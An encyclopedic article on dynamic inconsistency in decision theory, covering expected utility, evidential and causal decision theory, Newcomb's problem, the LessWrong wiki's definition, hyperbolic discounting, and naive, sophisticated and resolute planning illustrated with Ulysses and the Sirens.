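# Dynamic inconsistency as a test of decision theories

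## Plans, expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person but possibly anything else that can deliberate and act, ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. Philosophers compare rival theories largely by working out what each one recommends in invented cases. One fault they look for is dynamic inconsistency, which occurs when a theory recommends a plan in advance and then recommends against carrying it out, though nothing unforeseen has happened in between. Many decision theorists count such a conflict against a theory, while others think it comes from the agent's situation and not from a flaw in the theory. Much of the argument concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes in which the two best-known theories recommend opposite choices.

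### Trees and plans

Most textbook problems involve one choice at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls these static problems, and calls problems with a series of choices sequential. Decision theorists draw a sequential problem as a tree that forks at choice points, where the agent picks the branch, and at chance points, where the state of the world determines it.

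A landowner's plot may have oil under it. Drilling costs 30,000 dollars, and the oil, if there is any, will sell for 100,000. She puts the probability of oil at 20 per cent. For 2,000 dollars she can first order a survey, which comes back positive 80 per cent of the time if there is oil and 20 per cent if there is none. Her decision tree starts with a choice point with three branches: drill now, walk away, or order the survey. The survey branch leads to a chance point (positive or negative), and each result leads to a second choice point, where she drills or walks away.

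A plan specifies what to do at each choice point in the sequence. One plan is to order the survey, then drill if the result is positive and walk away if it is negative. Another is to walk away now. Since a plan settles every choice, the outcome then depends only on chance, so each plan has a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Gustafsson (2022) calls this distribution a prospect in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Comparing two plans means comparing their prospects.

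The usual way to compare them is by expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a plan or an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is a possible outcome, $p_i$ its probability and $u(o_i)$ its utility. For simplicity, suppose the landowner's utilities equal her gains and losses in dollars. Drilling at once is worth 0.2 × 100,000 − 30,000, an average loss of 10,000. Walking away is worth 0. Under the survey plan, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.8) that oil is there and the survey finds it, in which case she gains 68,000. There is also a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.2) of a false positive and a dry hole, in which case she loses 32,000. In the other 68 per cent of cases, the survey is negative and she loses only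 the fee. The survey plan is therefore worth 4,400 dollars on average, the most of the three.

That sum belongs to the start of the tree. To see what she should do further along, one needs a rule for how her beliefs change when the result arrives. Her degrees of belief before the evidence comes in are her prior. The standard rule for revising them is conditionalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into simple steps: drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one again. As a formula, the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ after learning $E$ is

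$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \,\&\, E)}{P(E)}$$

Scaling by a common factor preserves the ratios between the surviving possibilities, which is sensible because the evidence fits all of them.

If the survey is positive, the two negative possibilities are ruled out. "Oil and positive" and "no oil and positive" each had a probability of 16 per cent, so each rescales to 50 per cent. Drilling is now worth 0.5 × 100,000 − 30,000, or 20,000 dollars, and walking away is worth nothing, so she drills. (She has already paid the fee, so it doesn't affect the choice.) If the survey is negative, the probability of oil falls to about 6 per cent and drilling has an expected loss of about 24,000 dollars, so she walks away.

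So at each later choice point she wants to do what she planned. Her opinion about drilling may well have changed since the morning, but the plan covered that possibility. Someone who maximises expected utility and conditionalises ordinarily wants to follow her plan in this way, and the exceptions are rather special cases.

### Two ways to weigh an act

In the landowner's problem, drilling does not affect whether there is oil. In other problems, the probabilities often vary with the act, and then the formula for expected utility does not fully specify how to evaluate the act.

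Dominance reasoning can fail when the choice of act affects how likely each state is. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. Suppose a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. Passing is worth 5 without study and 1 with it, and failing is worth −2 without study and −8 with it. Not studying is better in both states, but the argument is bad because studying raises the student's chance of passing from 20 per cent to 90. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected utility of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

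Nobody disputes that the probabilities should depend on the act here. What decision theorists dispute is the kind of dependence that counts.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that gives the best expectation when she conditions on performing it. She supposes that she does $A$, treats this as a piece of evidence like any other, and asks how well off she should then expect to be:

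$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, u(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

The $S_i$ are the possible states of the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. It has several formulations. One of the neatest, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* as

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, u(A \,\&\, K_i)$$

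Each $K_i$ is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. The probabilities of these hypotheses are not conditional on the act, because each $K_i$ already specifies whatever influence the act has.

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.7 to "I pass only if I study", 0.2 to "I pass either way" and 0.1 to "I fail either way". Under CDT, studying has a value of 0.1, since he passes on the first two hypotheses and fails on the third. Not studying has a value of −0.6. Both values match those from EDT. The two theories agree because studying is evidence that he will pass only because it tends to cause him to pass, and most everyday decisions are like this.

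Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes a single formula for EDT and CDT, leaving the probability blank. The formula gives EDT if the blank is filled with the agent's credence (her degree of belief) conditional on the act, and CDT if it is filled with a credence that tracks what would happen if she were to perform the act. Statisticians would recognise this difference, which Sjölander (2026) illustrates with smoking in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The average welfare of the people who in fact smoke is a different quantity from the average welfare there would be if an outside intervention made everybody smoke.

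People hold EDT because it seems perverse to pick one option while expecting those who pick the other to do better. Others hold CDT because the point of choosing is to make good outcomes happen, and an act that is merely a sign of a good outcome does nothing to cause it.

### The two boxes

The theories differ when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

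An agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

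| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions that a proper Newcomb problem has to meet. The predictor's 99 per cent accuracy should be the same for people who take one box as for people who take two, and it should hold for this agent, given everything she knows about herself. The second condition fails in a game-show story that Neal takes from other authors, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. A contestant who is one knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she decides. The predictor's general success rate is therefore irrelevant to her. Neal also stipulates that the agent cares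 only about the money, in proportion to the amount, and only about this one round.

With those conditions in place, the EDT sums are short. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99:

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

If she takes both, the million is there only when the predictor has slipped:

$$V(\text{two boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

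When the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, EDT recommends one-boxing by a margin of 979,000 dollars. If $R$ is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher value whenever $R \times 1{,}000{,}000$ exceeds $1{,}000 + (1-R) \times 1{,}000{,}000$. This holds whenever $R$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Nozick thought that at 60 per cent everybody would take both boxes, although the EDT values are then 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for two. Neal, who is a two-boxer himself, suspects that plenty of people would still take one.

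For CDT the accuracy does not enter the comparison. The contents of the opaque box do not depend causally on the choice, so the agent uses the same probability for both acts. Call it $q$, her credence that the million is in the box:

$$U(\text{one box}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$U(\text{two boxes}) = q \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1-q) \times 1{,}000 = q \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing yields exactly 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing, whatever the value of $q$. This is a dominance argument, like the student's, but without his mistake. He ignored the effect of studying on his result, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can't affect their contents.

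Suppose she is a convinced causal decision theorist who fully expects to take both boxes. She then expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so her $q$ is about 0.01. CDT and EDT now both value two-boxing at 11,000 dollars, but they value one-boxing differently. EDT values it at 990,000 dollars, because if she turned out to be a one-boxer, the predictor would very probably have foreseen that too. CDT values it at 10,000 dollars, because the opaque box is almost certainly empty and would stay empty if she left the clear one behind.

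Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem in more than half a century, and each side has an argument that the other finds hard to dismiss. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got a million, while nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will want her to take both. Schwarz concludes that the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her to do, and that EDT recommends against it.

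The puzzle can arise without a predictor. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each confess or keep silent. Each is 80 per cent confident that the other, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Both serve five years if both confess and one year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing is better for a suspect whatever her partner does, so CDT recommends it. Under EDT, confessing has an expected sentence of 4 years and silence one of 2.4, so EDT recommends silence. Cases are called Newcomb-like when the payoff depends on a prediction of the choice, or on something else that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it.

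Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail, and that an agent who could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation would have a causal reason to take one box, since her choice might cause the predictor to fill it. The usual statement of the problem rules this out by stipulating that she is the person in the room and that the prediction has already been made.

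That stipulation also means that the problem begins after the predictor has filled the boxes. The calculations above all apply to that moment, and they involve no plan because the agent has only one choice to make. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) starts the problem earlier, before the predictor has acted, when the agent can still bind herself to one act or the other. The decision tree then has two choice points, so we can ask whether a theory gives the same advice at both.

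## The LessWrong wiki's definition and its three examples

Advice can change over time without conflict. A doctor who forbids running in March and recommends it in May hasn't contradicted herself if the patient's broken ankle healed in between. To tell whether a theory gives the same advice at both choice points, we need to know which differences between them count.

LessWrong is an online forum about rationality whose members keep a wiki of the terms they use. The wiki's very short page *Dynamic inconsistency* defines the term as a disagreement between your earlier and later selves about how the later one should act. More exactly, you think "if things turn out like X, I should do Y", things do turn out like X, and you don't do Y.

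The landowner with the oil survey is consistent by this standard, because whichever result arrives, she does what she had planned for it.

Both selves in the definition judge the later act. LessWrong users have a separate term, reflective inconsistency, for disagreements about the earlier act. *Reflective Inconsistency*, by Academian and Swimmer963, illustrates it with a bad bet. On Tuesday someone spends 5 dollars on a chance to win 6 if a fair coin lands heads, a chance worth only 3 dollars on average. She is reflectively inconsistent if she thinks on Wednesday that she should have known better, given what she knew on Tuesday, even if she won. Regretting the bet only because the coin landed tails doesn't count, since she couldn't have known that on Tuesday.

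### Whisky, swimming and smoking

The wiki page has three short exchanges between a Tuesday self and a Wednesday self. Only the whisky exchange is a case of dynamic inconsistency.

On Tuesday a man thinks that if he buys whisky on sale tomorrow and is extremely tempted to drink it before the weekend, he still shouldn't. On Wednesday he buys the whisky, feels tempted and drinks it immediately. Both conditions he imagined on Tuesday have come true. Had he thought only "I shouldn't drink it before the weekend", he could say on Wednesday that he had underestimated the craving, and it would be hard to tell whether he disagreed with his earlier judgment or had learned something new. But on Tuesday he had already considered that excuse and rejected it.

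In the swimming example, a man says on Tuesday that he doesn't want to go swimming that day, then goes on Wednesday. His choice doesn't contradict his earlier preference, because he had expressed no opinion about swimming on Wednesday. Swimming can also have different consequences on different days. Perhaps Monday wore him out, and by Wednesday he had recovered.

People new to the term often miss this. They take it to cover any uneven behaviour, and then reasonably object that uneven behaviour needn't be a fault. As in the swimming case, someone may clean his room on some days and not on others, although a clean room is worth the same to him every day, because he finds cleaning soothing on some days and a torment on others. But suppose guests are coming at the weekend, and he thinks on Monday that he should clean the room on Thursday, however annoying he finds it within the usual range. If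 on Thursday his annoyance is within that range and he decides that cleaning isn't worth it, he is inconsistent, because his two opinions about cleaning the room on Thursday conflict.

A person's preference can even differ from one date to another while her earlier and later selves agree. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* describes a person who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want wine two days in a row. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She would therefore like wine today but would prefer not to have it in ten days, and she still prefers not to have it when the tenth day comes.

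In the smoking example, the man thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money. On Wednesday he finds out that it causes lung cancer and changes his mind. The two opinions can be about the same cigarettes, but the Tuesday opinion depended on a false belief about what they would do to him. He might well go on smoking if there were a way to eliminate the risk, which suggests that what he wants has not changed.

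Together, the three verdicts suggest that a change of opinion counts as dynamic inconsistency only if it meets several conditions. Both opinions must be about the same act, on the same occasion and in the same circumstances. The earlier self must have foreseen those circumstances when forming its opinion, and the later self must have learned nothing that the earlier self had not considered. The question and the available options must also be the same at both times.

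A change of question is easy to overlook, and a well-known experiment on snacks shows how. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) let people choose between a healthy and an unhealthy snack a week ahead, and about half chose the healthy one. When the snacks arrived, the experimenters gave everyone a surprise chance to choose again, and only about a fifth took the healthy one. Researchers often cite this as a classic reversal of preference. But Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could behave in much the same way. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the unhealthy snack is worth 5 units less to her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 unit more. A week ahead, the unhealthy snack has an expected advantage of

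$$0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$$

so she orders the healthy one. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that she isn't gorged and switches.

She looks like the whisky drinker, but a week ahead she had to name a single snack to cover every state she might be in. If the experimenters had let her submit a plan, she would have asked for the healthy snack if gorged and the unhealthy one otherwise. That plan is worth 0.8 units more than always having the healthy snack, and it matches what she does on the day. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when the options lie along a scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point, almost no pattern of revised choices rules out consistency. To rule it out, researchers who know a person's full advance ranking need a pair of options whose order she is certain to reverse later. The whisky example avoids this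 difficulty because the man's "if" clause includes the temptation.

### Harder cases

Knowing on Tuesday that he would give in does not excuse the whisky drinker, because he can predict that he will drink the whisky and still judge that he shouldn't. His foresight does let him take precautions. If he stays away from the shop on Wednesday because he doesn't trust himself, the "if" clause of the wiki's conditional never comes true, so taken literally it doesn't count him as inconsistent. But he stayed away because he expected his Wednesday self to disagree with him, so the informal version, about disagreement, fits him better than the conditional.

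A reversal can be dynamically inconsistent even when it follows new information. Suppose the smoker had concluded on Tuesday that he should carry on even if smoking causes cancer. If he then hears that it does and quits, he is dynamically inconsistent, although he has learned just what the original smoker learned. If he had instead concluded that he should stop if smoking causes cancer, he would be carrying out his plan by quitting.

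The condition on information has to be phrased carefully. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz at first considers only problems in which no relevant information about the world arrives between the choices. That excludes the landowner's problem, because her survey result is highly relevant. In the discussion below the post, a reader proposes a weaker condition, that the agent should learn nothing unexpected, and Schwarz likes it. This condition allows the agent to learn what she chose at the first stage, for instance, because she expected to learn that. Schwarz thinks a coin toss would still break the condition, since nobody could have foreseen how it would land. This seems too strict for plans with branches. The landowner couldn't foresee the survey result either, but she had decided what to do about each possible result, and the wiki's conditional requires no more foresight than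 that.

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, build this into their account of planning. They treat a plan as a bundle of conditionals, with one for each thing the agent might learn, and define consistency as

$$\text{if } p \in D(n_a), \text{ then } p(n_b) \in D(n_b)$$

Here $n_a$ is a point in the decision tree and $n_b$ is a later one that the agent might reach by following plan $p$. $D(n)$ is the set of plans she finds acceptable at $n$, and $p(n_b)$ is what remains of $p$ at $n_b$. In words, if a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it must be acceptable at every later point it can lead to.

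The definition makes no exception for someone who changes his mind and then changes it back. Suppose the whisky drinker decides on Wednesday that he should drink, can't find a glass, and has returned to his original opinion by the time he finds one. He carries out his plan, but Huttegger and Rothfus would still count him as inconsistent, because on Wednesday he was heading for an outcome he thought was wrong at the time. They see no reason to give his Tuesday opinion priority.

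An agent may instead come to accept a plan she first rejected. Say she can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Oslo. She can take the Rome job now, or wait and then choose between Oslo and the Rome job at slightly lower pay. Waiting to take the Rome job at lower pay is a bad plan, since she could have the same job now for more. But if she has waited, the lower-paid Rome job is a reasonable choice, because she can't rank it against Oslo. Some authors would call this inconsistent too. Huttegger and Rothfus don't, and the wiki's conditional doesn't cover it either, since she never thought she should take Oslo.

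All of these cases concern people, and a person's inconsistency may not be the fault of the theory she accepts. The whisky drinker might accept a theory that recommends abstaining on both days but fail to follow it. Huttegger and Rothfus call a theory dynamically consistent only if every agent who conforms to it is guaranteed to be consistent, so evidence against a theory has to come from someone who follows it perfectly. Even then, a change in her desires could explain the reversal, because a theory that recommends pursuing one's aims will recommend different acts when those aims differ. A fair test therefore keeps the agent's basic desires fixed and has her revise her beliefs by conditionalisation.

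Some cases seem to meet all these conditions. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which the wiki page links to, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver arrives. She is good at predicting people, and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment. The traveller is entirely selfish, and what he does in the city will have no further consequences for him. Once he is there, according to both CDT and EDT, he should keep the money, because he has already been saved. If he follows either theory, the driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. The traveller isn't weak-willed, his desires are stable, and nothing in the city will surprise him.

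### Two readings of "should"

Whether CDT contradicts itself here depends on what we ask the traveller in the desert. We might ask him only about the later act: "Once you are in the city, should you hand over the money?" He would say no, because by then he will be safe, and paying will cost him 100 dollars and gain him nothing. He gives the same answer in the city, so on this reading CDT does not contradict itself.

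Or we might ask, "If you could choose a plan now, knowing that you would follow it, which plan should you choose?" The driver's decision depends on whether the hitchhiker is going to pay, so choosing to pay would get the hitchhiker rescued. CDT therefore recommends the plan to pay, but once he is in the city it recommends keeping the money, so on this reading it fails the test.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice in a hypothetical problem where the options are whole plans. A plan is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act in it when she comes to it. For the traveller who follows CDT, "pay if rescued" is choosable but not implementable.

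The choice of reading makes no difference in the whisky example. On Tuesday the man thinks both that drinking on Wednesday would be a mistake and that the best plan is to abstain, because nothing before Wednesday depends on which plan he has. The readings give different results for the traveller because the driver acts on her prediction before he reaches the city. The plan to pay is valuable because of what she does, and she has already done it by the time he has to pay.

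The wiki's conditional, "if things turn out like X, I should do Y", fits the question about the later act, while its gloss, "a failure to act (or prefer) according to plan", fits the other question. The definition only had to cover the whisky, swimming and smoking examples, so there was no reason to choose between the two questions.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni insists on the first reading. In DiGiovanni's view, the later self is deciding only on the later act, not on a sequence, so it has no obligation to make that act fit into a good sequence. Those who see the traveller's case as a failure of CDT take the second reading, so they need a reason why a plan he can't choose in the city should count against what he does choose there.

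Tests that ask about plans can give different results depending on exactly what they require. Schwarz finds a betting problem in which one version of CDT violates the principle that every choosable plan is implementable. The same version satisfies the formula from Huttegger and Rothfus in that problem, because the agent would be happy to finish the plan if she had begun it, but she doesn't begin it. The formula is more common in the literature, but Schwarz considers it less interesting than the principle. If beginning a plan would be irrational, it isn't clear why the agent's opinion of it should stay the same while she carries it out.

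### Committing early

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong page by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, has a stricter definition, which largely settles the matter in favour of plans. An agent is dynamically inconsistent by this definition if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The traveller in the desert would gladly commit to paying, so he is inconsistent, whatever he says about the later act taken alone. The word "strictly" excludes ties, so someone indifferent between two desserts isn't inconsistent if she commits to one on Tuesday but would have picked the other on Wednesday.

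Taken literally, the definition also covers the innocent smoker. On Tuesday he thinks cigarettes are harmless, so if he had to commit then, he might well prefer to commit to smoking. To exclude him, we have to add the conditions from the wiki's examples or let him commit to a plan that depends on what he learns.

The result can also depend on when the offer comes. In counterfactual mugging, which involves a coin toss and a predictor who simulates the agent, abramdemski and JoshuaFox find that an agent who follows CDT would commit to paying if the offer came before the predictor scanned her, but would refuse if it came afterwards, even if she still didn't know the result of the toss. So asking whether a theory endorses a choice in advance requires specifying how far in advance.

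*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a LessWrong post about AI, uses a related definition, under which an agent is inconsistent between two times if at the earlier one it would pay to restrict its choices at the later one. By this definition, a whisky drinker who wrongly believes that he will resist is not inconsistent, because he sees no use for a lock on the cabinet and would pay nothing for it. He is inconsistent by the wiki's definition, since he would choose to abstain if offered a free and binding choice between drinking and abstaining.

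### Game theory and economics

The wiki page credits its definition to game theory, where a plan is dynamically inconsistent if it is a player's best plan for some future period but stops being best once that period arrives. Threats are the usual example. In one from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft would cost her 100 dollars and the hunt another 50, and that Bob steals with probability 0.1 if he knows she would follow through and 0.8 if he knows she wouldn't. Planning to retaliate then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 150, or 15 dollars, compared with 0.8 × 100, or 80 dollars, for planning to let it go. But if Bob does steal, retaliating leaves her 150 dollars down instead of 100.

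Most game theorists would disregard Alice's threat because they require a solution to be subgame-perfect, meaning that each player's strategy must remain the best reply to the others from every point in the game onwards. Alice's strategy doesn't remain best after a theft. A defender of her plan would say that she does better overall by being someone who follows through, since she will rarely have to.

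Economists usually call dynamic inconsistency "time inconsistency", and they mostly study how people choose between payments on different dates. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) calls a person consistent if her ranking of two such payments doesn't depend on when she ranks them. To test this, Halevy asked first-year students in Vancouver how much they would want in one week instead of 100 dollars now, and how much in five weeks instead of 100 dollars in four. Four weeks later, the students again chose between an immediate payment and one a week later. The right comparison is between this new answer and their original answer about weeks four and five, since both concern the same money on the same dates.

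Many demonstrations instead compare the two answers from the first day. They ask people whether they would prefer 500 dollars today or 505 tomorrow, then whether they would prefer 500 in a year or 505 in a year and a day, and treat a switch as inconsistency. But a person who switches has, like the wine drinker, expressed two opinions on one day about different pairs of dates. The switch predicts a later disagreement only if her attitude to a given wait is the same whenever she is asked, and Halevy found that it often isn't. More than half of the students were consistent, but only three quarters of those gave matching answers on the first day. About half of the inconsistent students also gave matching answers that day, so the one-day test would have missed them.

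Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, reviews two sources of inconsistency that economists have studied. One is preferences that change over time, even without uncertainty, as in hyperbolic discounting, where people become disproportionately impatient as a reward gets close. The other is preferences among risky prospects that violate expected utility theory. Neither explains the inconsistency of the traveller in the desert, who wants the same things throughout and maximises expected utility at every step.

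## Preferences that change with time, and three ways to plan around them

Economists first studied dynamic inconsistency in an ordinary consumer, with no predictor involved. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. He picks the plan that looks best today and starts on it, but he can reconsider at any time. Strotz finds that he will generally abandon the plan, even if what he has and what he wants turn out just as he expected.

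A person's preferences can change with time because of how he discounts the future, that is, how much less a pleasure counts for him because it is still to come. Strotz separates two things that affect the weight a person gives a future pleasure. One is the calendar date. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. The other is how far away the date is. He may care little about the champagne in March because September is far off. The effect of distance changes as the day approaches, so his ranking of the champagne against other things can change too.

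### Hyperbolic and exponential discounting

Psychologists often describe people's impatience with a hyperbolic formula:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

$V$ is the present value of a reward, $A$ is its amount, $D$ is the delay in days, and $k$ is a number that is larger for more impatient people. In this example, someone chooses between 100 dollars on a given day and 150 dollars the day after, with $k = 1$, which represents extreme impatience but simplifies the arithmetic.

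| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 | Value of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 |

Ten days before the 100 is due, she prefers to wait for the 150. One day before, she is indifferent between them, and on the day itself she takes the 100. She has learned nothing in the meantime, and the payments and their dates are the same, but the extra day of waiting now matters more to her. Waiting one more day halves the value of a payment she could have now, but it reduces the value of a payment ten days away by only a twelfth.

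Exponential discounting multiplies the value by the same factor for every day of delay:

$$V = A\,\delta^{D}$$

Here $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the 100 dollars are $D$ days away, the 150 are $D + 1$ days away, and the ratio of their values is

$$\frac{150\,\delta^{D+1}}{100\,\delta^{D}} = 1.5\,\delta$$

The delay cancels out, so she prefers the 150 on every day if $\delta$ is above two thirds and the 100 on every day if it is below. An exponential discounter therefore never reverses her preference, however impatient she is. Under the hyperbolic formula the same ratio is $1.5(1+D)/(2+D)$, which falls from 1.375 ten days ahead to 0.75 on the day, so she switches from the 150 to the 100.

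Strotz proved that a consumer whose discounting depends only on delay will confirm his original plan at every later date only if he discounts at a constant rate. In Strotz's illustration, a man dividing his consumption between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative importance in 1957 as he did in 1956.

How closely real people resemble the woman in the table is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often have discount curves that cross in this way. It describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever a chance to save comes up. However, the table applies the same formula, with the same $k$, to the woman on every day, but Halevy's students often changed their attitude to a given wait.

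### Binding yourself, or planning for your own disobedience

Strotz thinks someone who notices that he keeps abandoning his plans has two sensible options. He can precommit, by making the later act irrevocable or by arranging a penalty if he abandons the plan. Or he can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan he won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest.

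Strotz saw precommitment throughout ordinary life. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He wondered why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

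His list doesn't include sticking to the original plan. He thinks it isn't rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one. A man who drops yesterday's plan today is acting rationally, and he was also acting rationally yesterday if he tried to prevent this.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Strotz's model, preferences reverse because time passes. According to Lotito, the economist Peter Hammond argued in 1976 that the reversal itself matters and its cause is not essential. His example is a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But if he starts, he will become addicted and prefer to continue, so his preferences change because of his own decision rather than the passage of time.

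Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens, which Strotz quoted at the head of his paper, has the same structure. Ulysses has to sail past an island where the Sirens' singing lures sailors to stay. At the first choice point, he can sail unbound or have his crew tie him to the mast, in which case the ship carries him home. If he sails unbound, he reaches a second choice point when he hears the song, and he can then continue home or stay. Before the voyage, he would most like to sail unbound and get home. Getting home in ropes is humiliating but acceptable, and staying on the island is the worst outcome. Once he hears the song, he will prefer to stay.

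A naive chooser ignores the fact that his preferences will reverse. He treats all three plans as open to him and picks the best. A naive Ulysses therefore gives no order about the mast, hears the song and stays.

A sophisticated chooser plans around his preference reversals by working backwards from the end of the decision tree. Ulysses predicts that if he sailed unbound, he would stay on the island at the second choice point, so he rules out the plan to sail unbound and continue home. That leaves being tied up or living on the island, and he chooses to be tied up.

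A resolute chooser carries out the original plan even when their preferences change. A resolute Ulysses would sail unbound, hear the Sirens' song, want to stay, and continue home because that was his plan.

| Chooser | Before the island | On hearing the song | Result, by his first ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sails unbound | Stays | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Orders the ropes | Has no choice left | Second best |
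| Resolute | Sails unbound | Continues home | Best |

Homer's Ulysses is a sophisticated planner. His decision tree includes the option of being tied to the mast, and he takes it because he has predicted what he would do otherwise. The sophisticated agent in Hammond's drug example has no way to precommit, so he never starts taking the drug.

The naive and the resolute Ulysses do the same thing at first, so resoluteness is risky for anyone unsure of himself, because if his resolve fails he ends up on the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the approaches may disagree partly about how to read the decision tree. One could take the branch "continue home" to mean only that nothing would physically prevent Ulysses from sailing on. Then the resolute plan is available, and he should want to be the kind of person who can follow it. But if he is certain that he would stay,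 the branch is not a real possibility for him, and the sophisticated chooser has merely described his situation correctly.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) discusses with graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Before they reach the island, he tells them to ignore his later pleas, but once he is tied to the mast he begs them to untie him. Strotz doubted that there was a principled answer, because he thought of a person over time as a series of different individuals with competing interests. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future, except the near future. For example, he would let a man decide how much to save for the rest of his life, starting a couple of years from now. This rule favours the earlier Ulysses, who is still some way from temptation, but it doesn't show that the later one is making a mistake by his own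 standards.

### The case for resoluteness

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, and its appeal is easiest to see when sophistication does badly. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an everyday example. At the start of a coffee break, a woman would most like to watch one episode of a TV show. Watching none would be dull, but watching two would be worse, because she wouldn't finish her work. After one episode she will prefer to watch another, but after the second she will wish she had stopped at one.

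If she is sophisticated, she predicts all this and watches nothing. Her foresight leads her to an outcome that she always ranks below another one on the tree, because even when she is most tempted, she prefers one episode to none. She gives up the first episode to stop herself watching the second, whereas a resolute woman would watch the first and then stop.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that we should not judge acts one at a time. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, which sometimes requires an act that serves them less well than another would. This means giving up a principle Lotito calls separability, which requires an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as she would if the tree had started there. Ulysses would stay if somebody dropped him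 beside the island with no plan, but the resolute Ulysses goes home because he arrives there in the middle of a plan.

In Gauthier's version, when the time comes to carry out a resolution, an agent compares how well she will do by keeping it with how well she would have done if she had never made it. Without her resolution, the television viewer would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. By keeping it, she gets to watch one episode. Even at the moment of temptation she prefers one episode to none, so by Gauthier's test she should stop after one.

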